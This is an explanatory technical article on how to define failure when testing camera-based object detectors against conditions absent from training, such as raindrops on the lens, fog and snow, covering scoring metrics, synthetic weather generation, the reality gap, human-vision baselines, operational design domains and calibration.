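# Defining failure by observed behaviour when a neural network meets untested environmental conditions

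## Why failure has to be defined before the effect is known

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on. Cars, drones and mobile robots use these networks to find people, vehicles and obstacles. Developers train them on large collections of example images, but no collection covers all the weather, light and dirt that a camera will be exposed to in use. Environmental conditions are phenomena that change what the sensor receives, such as rain, fog, dust and glare. To learn how a condition absent from the training images affects a network, a developer has to run a test, with a rule that separates failure from acceptable behaviour. Defining failure by observed behaviour means writing that rule in terms of quantities a tester can record while the network runs, such as the share of pedestrians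 it finds.

Suppose a car has a forward camera and an object detector that its developers trained only on road images from clear days. A raindrop lands on the lens. A small drop over the sky may not change the detector's output, but a larger drop, or one lower in the frame, may make the detector stop reporting a cyclist it reported a moment earlier. Later the car drives into fog, which washes out the whole image instead of one patch.

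The effect can be large. For *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) recorded a pedestrian with a camera on a research car, first in dry weather and then in December rain. An off-the-shelf detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the dry frames and 8.3% of the wet ones. Blowing a curtain of air across the lens raised the wet figure to 41.6%. The test used one camera, one small detector and 100 seconds of video per condition, so the percentages are weak evidence about other cars. Under the team's second measure, a test succeeded if the detector found the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, so a recording could pass even if the detector missed the pedestrian in most frames.

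### What a detector does, and how to score it

A deep neural network performs simple calculations in successive layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The first layer takes in pixel values and the last gives the answer. During training, a program compares that answer with the correct one for each of many thousands of images and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, without anyone writing down what an object such as a bicycle looks like.

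In image classification, the network's last layer scores every category, and the network returns the highest-scoring one as the image's label. Object detection is harder because an image may contain any number of objects, or none. For each object it reports, the detector gives a box around it, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a confidence threshold and discard detections that score below it.

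The confidence threshold affects what a tester will call a miss. *GSRAIN* (2026) added simulated rain to three-dimensional reconstructions of real traffic scenes and ran two detectors on the result. For a pale car close to the camera, confidence stayed near 0.85 however hard it rained. For a darker car further away, it fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4, so the car still counts as detected with a threshold of 0.3 but not with a threshold of 0.5. In the heaviest rain, one of the detectors also labelled the darker car a truck, an error that would not show up in a count of objects found.

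Testers score a detector by comparing its output with the ground truth, the correct answers, which are usually boxes that people drew and labelled by hand. A reported object counts as correct if its category matches and its box overlaps the ground-truth box closely enough. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The F-score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The invented counts below are for a set of images containing 100 cyclists.

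| | Clean lens | Raindrop on lens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists found | 90 | 60 |
| Cyclists missed | 10 | 40 |
| Reports with no cyclist there | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | 60 ÷ 64 = 0.94 |
| Recall | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| F-score | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The raindrop has quadrupled the number of missed cyclists, but precision has gone up, so a tester who had decided to record only precision would conclude that the drop did no harm. Recall has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, but the calculation doesn't determine which values count as failure. The tester also can't call every missed cyclist a failure, because the detector misses ten of them through a clean lens. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats such imperfection as permanent and asks engineers to design the rest of the system around it.

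### No written rule to break

Testers of ordinary software may argue about how to find failures, but they seldom argue about what counts as one. A program that calculates income tax, for example, has a written specification, and it fails when its result differs from the one specified.

A neural network has no such document. According to the National Academies, data specify what a machine-learning component should do, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Developers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an image between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption is reasonable for a cyclist in a slightly different jacket, but much weaker for a cyclist seen through water on the lens when every training image was taken with a clean one.

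Better drafting would not have closed this gap. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning for vision precisely because they cannot write clear requirements for it. For example, it is hard to state in terms of pixel values when an image contains a cyclist, and the drop makes it harder.

Requirements are easier to write for a whole car than for its detector. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies, one of whom gave the example of a car that should not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. That goal is clear, but it is harder to derive from it how many cyclists a detector may miss through a wet lens. Interviewees raised connecting these two levels as one of their difficulties.

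Software testers call the general difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an observed output is right, and the problem is the lack of a good one. Barr, Harman and colleagues sorted the possible sources of oracles in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A tester may have a formal specification, or may derive an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Some faults need neither, because the program crashes. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. A detector that misses a cyclist still returns a well-formed list, with one entry too few, so there is no crash to reveal the fault.

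Barr and colleagues also use the term "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody can have such an oracle except in trivial cases, but human labels contain errors. Annotators leave out boxes or put them in the wrong place, and one practitioner whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights than by day.

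Labels still help a good deal with the raindrop. The tester can add a simulated drop to a labelled photograph from a clear day. The cyclist has not moved, so the old label holds, and the tester can mark each output right or wrong. But the labels do not determine whether a miss counts when the drop covers the cyclist so completely that no person could find him either, or how many misses, of which objects, make the detector's behaviour under that drop a failure.

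### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Many errors never affect the service delivered, so they never become failures. In the tax program, the mistyped line of code is the fault, the wrong figure in memory is the error and the wrong bill is the failure. A programmer can trace the wrong bill back to that line and correct it.

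The raindrop is an external fault, and under these definitions an external fault does harm only where some internal weakness in the system lets it. In the detector, that weakness is hard to locate. One engineer may blame the missing rain images, another the confidence threshold, and a third the millions of weights, and none of these explanations is wrong on its own. The weakness can therefore only be "hypothesized". Testers can record the detector's behaviour without settling the argument, which is the main practical reason for defining failure at that level.

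According to Avizienis and colleagues, a service can fail either by breaching its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A detector that loses cyclists in the rain can therefore still have failed even if its specification never mentioned rain. Someone still has to say what the detector was for in enough detail to test it against that purpose.

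A definition of failure must also name the system it applies to, because the same event can be a failure at one level and an error at another. If a detector misses a cyclist, the detector has failed, but for the car the miss is an error that may or may not lead to a harmful action. In the driving simulations of *GSRAIN*, a driving network hit a car cutting in ahead of it in rain of 8.5 and 12 millimetres an hour, but did not hit a stationary car in its lane at either intensity. Eight test settings are too few to estimate how often rain that heavy causes a crash, but they show that the amount of rain does not by itself determine whether the car fails.

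### Known unknowns

Engineers call the raindrop a known unknown. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase famous at a press briefing in February 2002, and fortiss (2022), a research institute in Munich, put his words at the head of a white paper on safe AI. The research proposal *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds* defines known unknowns as uncertainties for which an AI system has a probabilistic model, and unknown unknowns as aspects of the environment that it does not model at all. A weaker sense is enough for testing a detector, where a known unknown is a condition whose appearance somebody can describe but whose effect on the network nobody has measured. The tester can draw a raindrop of any size anywhere in the image without knowing how often such drops occur.

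Testing in advance can address only known unknowns, because nobody can simulate or schedule a test for a condition that nobody has thought of. A failure rule about behaviour is still of some use in such conditions. "Recall for cyclists must not fall below 0.80" doesn't mention rain, so it applies equally to a smear of some substance that no tester imagined. On the road, however, nobody has the labels needed to calculate recall, and the National Academies warn that automatic methods for detecting novel inputs are also imperfect.

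### The circle

Even for a raindrop, it helps to know the effect before writing a failure rule, but the purpose of the test is to discover that effect. The drop might lower the detector's confidence across the board, hide only small objects, or produce cyclists that do not exist, and each of these calls for a different measure. A rule written before the test may therefore rely on the wrong measure, such as precision in the table above, but a tester who waits until recall has fallen to 0.60 may be tempted to set the limit at 0.55 so that the detector passes.

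Practitioners mostly accept this. One person Habibullah and colleagues interviewed described starting with rough requirements and learning from real-world tests "exactly how we want to behave". That is probably the only way to work with a prototype on a closed track, but it is harder to justify when the learning takes place on public roads.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote gives general rain as an example of something that wipers may clear. This defines the condition partly by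 its effect, so an investigator must know how the system performed in a particular bank of fog before deciding whether that fog qualifies.

The alleged defect is also defined narrowly, as the failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes further crashes, revealed in Tesla's responses, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A tester measuring recall would count each of these as a perception failure, whether or not the system warned the driver. Under the regulator's definition, a system that missed the same vehicle but alerted the driver in good time would not show the alleged defect. Both definitions are defensible, but they would lead engineers to repair different things. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a performance metric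 in the company's internal documents, and to say whether the definition has changed over time.

One way to define failure without first knowing the effect on the network is to base the rule on human performance, as Hu and colleagues do. About 2,000 participants looked at pictures altered by frost, blur, changed brightness and similar effects, and their answers showed how strong each alteration could get before it affected human recognition of a car. Within that range, the network's accuracy must not drop either. But this rule counts any measurable drop as a failure, however little it matters on the road, and it does not cover images that people also fail to recognise.

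Alternatively, the tester can fix in advance only which quantities to record, and set the limits for failure after seeing how they vary. Enki, a search tool from Michigan State University, looks for raindrops that make a network behave in different ways, without a definition of bad behaviour. The user can later sort the results into categories such as "degraded". This requires less foresight than a full failure rule, but still some, because a harm that affects none of the recorded quantities will not appear in the results.

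So the user has to supply two specifications before anything runs. The first describes the condition. For the raindrop, it gives the permitted ranges of position, radius and blur. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that two industry standards, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503, already require automated-driving tests to specify environmental conditions, with weather and visibility among the key elements. The second specification lists the behaviour to observe.

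The remaining decisions follow from these two, in a fairly strict order. The tester first settles which altered images the detector ought to handle, which quantities to record on them, and how far apart two sets of results must be to count as different behaviour. The tester then sets the limits that mark some behaviour as failure, decides whether such a failure matters to the car, and looks for a substitute for labels to use once the car is on the road. Taking these steps out of order can make the results misleading. Suppose that the drop in the table completely covers 25 of the 100 cyclists. If the tester leaves those 25 out, recall rises from 0.60 to 60 ÷ 75, or 0.80, even though the detector has not changed.

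## Describing the condition and deciding which images the network must handle

A tester who has no photographs of raindrops needs a way to turn clear photographs into wet ones. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the dissertation that describes Enki, writes this step as a function:

x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is an image without the condition, g is a list of numbers describing one instance of the condition, and x′ is the image as the camera would have recorded it with that instance present. T is the program that turns x into x′. Each choice of g is called a context. For a raindrop, g holds the drop's horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. The tester can apply the same g to thousands of street scenes, so the result describes the drop's effect in general rather than its effect on one photograph.

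The user also sets a permitted range for each number. Langford used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of single objects, and KITTI, a collection of road scenes taken by a car's camera.

| Parameter | CIFAR-10 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 to 31 pixels | 0 to 1241 pixels |
| Vertical position | 0 to 31 pixels | 0 to 374 pixels |
| Radius | 0 to 9 pixels | 0 to 123 pixels |
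| Blur | 1 to 2 pixels | 9 to 18 pixels |
| Brightness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The largest drop allowed covers about a tenth of a KITTI image and a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image if it lies entirely inside the frame. Nothing in the table comes from measurements of real drops on a lens.

### Ways to make the images

Langford's program draws each drop by ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene, and treats the drop as a stationary hemisphere. Real drops are hard to imitate. *Rainy screens* (2020) explains that a drop on glass acts as a fish-eye lens, so the small picture inside it comes from a wider area than the drop covers. Some of that light comes from outside the camera's view, so the clear photograph doesn't contain it. *UnfairGAN* (2021) criticises an earlier raindrop collection for its neat circles and ellipses, since the shapes of real drops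 vary far more. The drop and the street behind it also differ in focus, which is why *Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (2024) left synthetic drops out of its experiments.

Fog has a standard formula, the Koschmieder model. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites its use by Sakaridis and colleagues, who added uniform fog to clear street scenes. For each pixel,

foggy value = clear value × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

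where d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog and A is the brightness of the fog itself. With β at 0.03 per metre, a cyclist 20 metres away keeps 55% of his contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. The tester therefore needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, and any error in the estimated distances becomes an error in the fog.

Generative models learn the look of a condition from examples instead of simulating its physics. According to Langford, they need a large enough collection of real pictures of the condition, and they give the developer less control over the result. They may also change what is in the scene. *DILLEMA* (2025) used an image generator to alter driving scenes and asked people whether the road, vehicles and pedestrians had been preserved. Pedestrians had been preserved in 11 of the 13 checks on which the assessors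 agreed (84.6%). The sample is tiny, but in the other two cases a detector could have been penalised for missing someone who was no longer in the picture.

Physical tests use real water. *Rainy screens* displayed clear street photographs on a monitor and photographed them through wet glass. This gives real drops and keeps the existing labels usable, but a flat screen puts the whole street at one distance from the lens. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* reports that an outdoor rain rig can produce about the right amount of rain per hour but with too many small, slow drops. Photographs of real bad weather avoid these faults, but they are scarce, and someone has to label them. Foggy Driving, a collection of real fog images, contains 101.

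### How well simulated weather predicts real weather

The difference between a simulated condition and the real one is called the reality gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces it to many sources besides the weather effect, including the sensor, the background and the arrangement of the scene. Langford assumed the gap was small enough to ignore for raindrops, but warned that anyone using synthetic images for a safety-critical system would have to check them first.

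That assumption holds better for some conditions than for others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on synthetic effects with their scores on photographs of real bad weather and darkness. The correlation over all effects was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did. The synthetic snow didn't look like real snow, so a tester who judged the simulations by eye might well have rejected the best simulation.

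A high correlation means that networks that do well in simulated snow tend to do well in real snow, but they could all still do much worse in real snow than in simulation. The result therefore better supports choosing between two detectors than setting a rule such as "recall in snow must not fall below 0.80".

A training experiment also casts doubt on synthetic fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did marginally worse in real fog than a detector trained only on clear weather. A second synthetic fog collection also gave no convincing advantage. Errors in the estimated distances may partly explain these results. Whatever the cause, a detector's score in simulated fog is weak evidence of how it will behave in real fog.

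### Why the ranges are part of the failure definition

In Langford's study, brightness ran from 0, a black image, to 1, the original. At 0 all the images are identical, so the network gives the same answer for every one. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so that answer is right one time in ten, however the network is trained.

This affects any average taken over the range. Langford's classifier was right on 91% of unaltered images. Suppose dimming lowers its accuracy to 80% on images that are still readable and to 10% on unreadable ones, which make up a share u of the test images. The measured accuracy is then 80% × (1 − u) + 10% × u.

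| Share of unreadable images | Measured accuracy | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 11 points |
| 10% | 73% | 18 points |
| 30% | 59% | 32 points |
| 50% | 45% | 46 points |

The network is the same in every row, so if the tester defines failure as a drop of more than 20 points, whether it fails depends on the darkest image the tester permits. In Langford's experiment, accuracy was about 53 points lower under the brightness settings that Enki selected than under random settings. Unreadable images alone could account for the whole gap only if they made up roughly two-thirds of the selected set, but a smaller share would still have widened it.

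A range can also be too narrow. Brightness stopped at 1, so no image was brighter than the original and the brightness test did not cover glare.

The tester also has to decide how often to draw each value within the range. Hu and colleagues drew parameter values uniformly and acknowledged that this may not suit every use, since heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. Average performance over uniformly drawn raindrops is an estimate of performance in the rain only if real drops follow the same distribution.

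The limits are less arbitrary if they come from real photographs. For *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of networks that count people in crowds, researchers measured two visual statistics in real rain images and two in real snow images. They kept each synthetic effect between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This method requires some photographs of the condition and leaves out the most extreme weather, in which failures are probably most common. The researchers also note that they checked only selected features of the images' appearance, not whether networks respond to synthetic weather as they would to real weather.

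### When the drop hides the pedestrian

An alteration preserves the label if the correct answer for the original image is still correct for the altered one. For example, slightly dimming a photograph of a pedestrian preserves the label. If a raindrop on the lens hides her completely, the case is debatable, because she is still in the street but the picture no longer shows her.

One view is that the detector has not failed, because it can only report what is in the image. Counting this miss as a failure would reward guessing, and a detector that learned to report pedestrians behind every smear would make the car brake constantly. Langford takes this position on training, and recommends leaving out any image in which the drop completely hides the object.

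But the pedestrian is still on the road, and the car can still hit her. A car that cannot see part of the road ahead should slow down, rely on another sensor or ask the driver to take over. A tester who discards every image with an obscured view won't find out whether it does. Single images also leave out information the car could use from earlier frames, since a pedestrian who was visible half a second ago is probably still nearby.

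These views concern different systems, so the tester can act on both. In the earlier example, the drop completely covered 25 of the 100 cyclists. The tester can report a recall of 0.80 for the 75 visible cyclists, state next to it that 25 were hidden, and use those 25 as cases for a test of the whole car. Reporting only the 0.80 would make the drop look less dangerous than it is, while reporting only the recall of 0.60 for all 100 would lead engineers to retrain the detector for a problem that retraining can't solve.

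The tester should decide which objects count as hidden before running the detector, to avoid the temptation to excuse misses afterwards. This is fairly easy with a simulated drop, because the program provides the drop's outline and the labels give the pedestrian's box. The tester can calculate how much of the box the drop covers and exclude, say, any pedestrian whose box is more than 90% covered. This threshold is only a rough guide, because water is transparent and a covered pedestrian may still be recognisable as a smear of colour.

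### Generated images that no longer match their labels

A drop hides part of a picture, but some test generators change what the picture shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since a crudely edited photograph of a dog can look fake and still obviously show a dog. It also doesn't have to keep its original label. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid but the original label is now wrong.

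Riccio and Tonella ran five generators, each of which alters or creates images until a classifier makes a mistake, on handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. They had 220 people label the results, with two people per image, and discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity. On average, people accepted 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers as valid, but only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. For two of the generators the figure was 9%, so a person would also have disagreed with the label on most of the supposed failures they produced.

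Checking thousands of images by hand takes a lot of work, so the study also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and rejects any image that the network rebuilds badly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human verdict 78% of the time. One generator often lightened the black background of the handwritten digits. People accepted 81% of its images, but each validator accepted only 35%, because the training images all had black backgrounds. A validator trained on clear road scenes might reject images with raindrops for the same reason, which would remove the known unknown that the tester wanted to study.

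More recent generators produce fewer bad images, but those that remain are concentrated among the apparent failures. In a random sample of 300 images from *DILLEMA*, only one no longer matched its label. Among the images that the classifier got wrong, people judged 82.7% to be valid. An image that has lost its object is more likely to be misclassified, so a tester with time to inspect only a few hundred images should inspect the apparent failures.

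Restraining the generator also helps. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the share of handwritten-digit tests that people accepted rose from 44% to 80% under a moderate restraint, though there were only two assessors and the 44% figure is based on 25 images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports separate scores for label preservation and realism, and a third measure for images people were unsure about. An "unsure" category would suit the half-covered pedestrian, whom a tester must otherwise label "visible" or "hidden".

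### What people can still see

To find the limits for their rule based on human performance, Hu and colleagues showed participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked whether it contained a car. For each of eight effects, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures, and the team collected the same number of judgements on the originals.

The team measured each alteration by its visible result because the same setting can have opposite effects, as when brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one. Their measure, Δv, is 1 minus an established image-quality score called VIF, so 0 means no visible harm and 1 means all the visual information is gone. The limit for each alteration is the Δv at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the original images. It was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for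 colour changes. On the small, coarse CIFAR-10 pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61, so a limit measured with one kind of image doesn't apply to another.

None of the 13 classifiers that the team tested met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very strict. Under added noise, ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points on the estimate. Passing required 95% confidence that it had lost no accuracy, and a network with a true loss of exactly zero would pass only about one time in twenty. Some of the other results were clearer, such as one network's loss of eight points on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast that people could still recognise.

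Members of the same group repeated the comparison on a larger scale. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 7,718 participants, 14 effects and 16 object categories, with images ranging from untouched to completely ruined. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, but the three best networks did better than people under very heavy noise (Δv above 0.85).

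By 2025, the best networks could match or beat the best people on at least one demanding test. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared networks with 19 people over 11,400 laboratory trials. They invented six artificial distortions for the test, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs, because the huge web collections used for training already contain blur and bad weather. Neither experiment involved finding pedestrians on a wet road, but together they make it hard to defend human sight as the limit of what a tester may demand. In a nearly black photograph, pixel values of 3 and 5 look the same to a person, but a network can tell them apart. Human visibility works better as a minimum, which a developer can raise if the camera and network are capable of more.

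Human perception is also a poor guide to which effects a tester can treat as interchangeable. Shen and colleagues found that two kinds of random noise affected human accuracy in the same way, while most networks coped better with one than with the other. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that object detectors can also respond differently to changes that look alike. A tester who drops an effect because it looks like one already tested may miss a failure.

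Automatic image-quality scores are cheaper than human participants but less reliable. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used such a score to separate failures on plausible images from failures on invalid ones, and found that one image could be readable and another unreadable even when both had the same score. They leave the choice of cut-off score to someone who knows the application.

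Such scores describe the whole picture, so a small raindrop can hide a distant pedestrian and barely change the score. The drop also distorts the scene behind it, and Shen and colleagues note that their measure doesn't cover geometric changes. For raindrops, it would make more sense to show people the altered image and ask whether they can see each labelled pedestrian.

### The operational design domain

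A car may not be approved to drive in some fog that people can see through. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to operate. The domain might include daytime fog with visibility above 100 metres and exclude anything denser. If the detector misses a pedestrian inside the domain, that counts as a failure. The developer makes no promise about detection outside the domain, but the car must still recognise that it has left the domain and respond safely.

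For fog, the tester can translate the domain into a range for g. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so a visibility of 100 metres corresponds to the β of 0.03 used above, and the permitted range runs from 0 to 0.03. Falling rain also has a physical scale, and *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) uses intensities of 25, 50 and 100 millimetres an hour. But the size in pixels of a drop on the lens depends on the lens, its coating and the airflow around it as well as on the rainfall. A domain that permits "moderate rain" therefore doesn't determine how large a drop the detector must tolerate, so somebody has to measure the drops on that particular camera.

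A domain that permits rain and fog also permits both at once, and separate tests don't cover the combination. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that works in fog and with motion blur but fails when they occur together. Testing every combination of three effects at six levels each, counting "absent" as a level, takes 216 tests, and a fourth effect raises the total to 1,296. Their tool runs only the tests with one or two effects and predicts the results of the rest, with an overall error below 7% on the five classification tasks they tried. They caution that the prediction may be wrong if three effects interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair.

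All of this applies only when somebody has written T for the condition. Hu and colleagues judged 954 of the 1,470 entries on a published checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision to be relevant to altered images. Two standard software libraries contained 50 effects, 31 of which were both related to safety and continuously adjustable. They tested eight, each representing one entry on the checklist. T also limits what can be tested within a single condition. Langford notes that real drops can run down a lens and leave streaks, but the simulated drops never move, so no setting of position, radius and blur can show how a streak affects the detector.

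## Choosing which behaviour to record

After running the detector on a set of images with the same raindrop added, the tester has a list of boxes for each image, a confidence score for each box and possibly the output of every neuron in the network. To compare one raindrop with another, the tester reduces the data to a few behaviour metrics, such as recall for pedestrians. The list of metric values under one context, such as a particular raindrop, is that context's behaviour profile.

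| Behaviour metric | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, F-score, recall by object type | Labels |
| Recall by distance | Labels and the distance to each object |
| Calibration error | Labels and confidence scores |
| Divergence from the clean-image output | The network's scores for both versions of each image |
| Neuron coverage, activation pattern | The output of every neuron |

The metrics in the last two rows don't use labels, so they are easy to calculate but can't show whether an answer is right.

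### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. If 95 of 100 pictures show cars and five show cyclists, a network that always answers "car" is 95% accurate even though it misses every cyclist. Langford therefore had Enki record a separate F-score for each category.

An F-score does not show which kind of error the network makes. In the earlier raindrop example, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.60. If those values were swapped, the F-score would be the same, but the detector would miss six cyclists in 100 instead of 40 and raise many more false alarms.

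Recall counts misses directly, but a single figure for all objects mostly reflects how well a detector finds vehicles. One of Langford's detectors found 88% of all objects in unaltered KITTI images, including 94% of vehicles but only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. These figures are consistent with about three in four objects being vehicles. With that mix, a raindrop could halve recall for pedestrians and cyclists to 35% while overall recall fell only to 79%.

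Distance matters too, especially in fog. Suppose a test set contains 50 nearby pedestrians and 50 distant ones. In fog the detector finds 48 of the nearby ones and 12 of the distant ones, and with a raindrop on the lens it finds 30 of each. Recall is 0.60 both times, but in fog the detector detects people late, while with the raindrop it misses many who are already close.

Differences between the objects can even reverse the apparent effect of the weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. On two winter datasets, the detectors scored higher as snowfall grew heavier. Deleting the points from snowflakes raised the scores on one dataset, but the upward trend remained. The cars in the heavy-snow scans had more laser points on them, possibly because settled snow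 enlarges a car's surface and scatters light back more evenly. On the dataset with the heavier snow, a car's distance and the number of points on it best predicted whether a detector found it, while snowfall intensity had almost no predictive value. Anyone who compares recordings from clear and snowy days has to check for such differences, but adding simulated snow to clear scans avoids the problem because the cars are the same in both versions.

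Most benchmarks report average precision. To calculate it, the tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, records the precision at each level of recall, and averages those values. The mean over all object categories is called mAP, or mAP50 if a box counts as correct when its overlap with the labelled box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

Average precision covers all thresholds, but a car runs with one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* makes this objection and reports that a detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, against a target of 20%. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within the target, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A tester who recorded only recall would have seen the improvement but not the false alarms.

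### Confidence and calibration

Confidence scores can give an early warning, because a detector may become less sure of a cyclist before it loses them. But the average confidence of the reported objects is misleading, because it can rise when detection gets worse. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports two cyclists with a confidence of 0.9 and three with 0.6, an average of 0.72. If a raindrop lowers every score by 0.15, the three weaker detections disappear, and the average of the remaining two is 0.75. Counting each lost cyclist as zero gives an average of 0.30, which is more informative but requires labels.

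A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the reports it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the reports into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of reports in the bin and N is the total. If a detector makes 100 reports, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 are correct, its ECE is 0.30.

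Good calibration lets the developer set a threshold based on how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes keeping a box if the probability that it shows a real object is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. A user who would accept nine should keep every box with a probability of 0.1 or more. If the scores overstate or understate the true probabilities, the rule no longer gives the balance the user chose.

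The expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the objects that the detector reports. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, was quite well calibrated in clear weather, with an ECE of 0.016, and slightly better calibrated at night, with an ECE of 0.014. But its recall for pedestrians fell from 0.45 in clear weather to 0.25 at night, which means it missed three in four pedestrians at night.

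### How far the output moves

Instead of asking whether an answer is right, the tester can measure how far it moves from the answer for the clean image. Langford does this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P, Q) = Σ P_i × ln(P_i ÷ Q_i)

P holds the network's probabilities for the clean image and Q its probabilities for the altered one. If they are identical, D is 0. Langford then defines the network's robustness on an image x as

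ψ(x) = 1 ÷ max D(P(x), P(x + δ))

where x + δ is the image altered by one context, and the maximum is taken over all the contexts tested. The worst raindrop thus determines the score, and the average of ψ over all test images is the network's robustness.

Consider a classifier with two categories, "cyclist" and "other". For a clean photograph of a cyclist it gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One raindrop changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and a larger drop to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.037 for the small drop. For the large one it is

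0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

so ψ is 1 ÷ 0.226, or about 4.4. The network still gives the right answer in both cases.

The table applies the same calculation to four photographs of cyclists, using the worst raindrop for each.

| Probability of "cyclist", clean | With raindrop | Answer, clean | Answer with raindrop | Divergence | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Right | Right | 0.226 | 4.4 |
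| 0.51 | 0.49 | Right | Wrong | 0.0008 | 1,250 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Wrong | Right | 1.76 | 0.57 |

The raindrop causes a new error only in the second row, where measured robustness is very high. In the last row, where measured robustness is lowest, it corrects an error. The formula measures how much the network's output changes, and the output changes very little when the network is consistently wrong.

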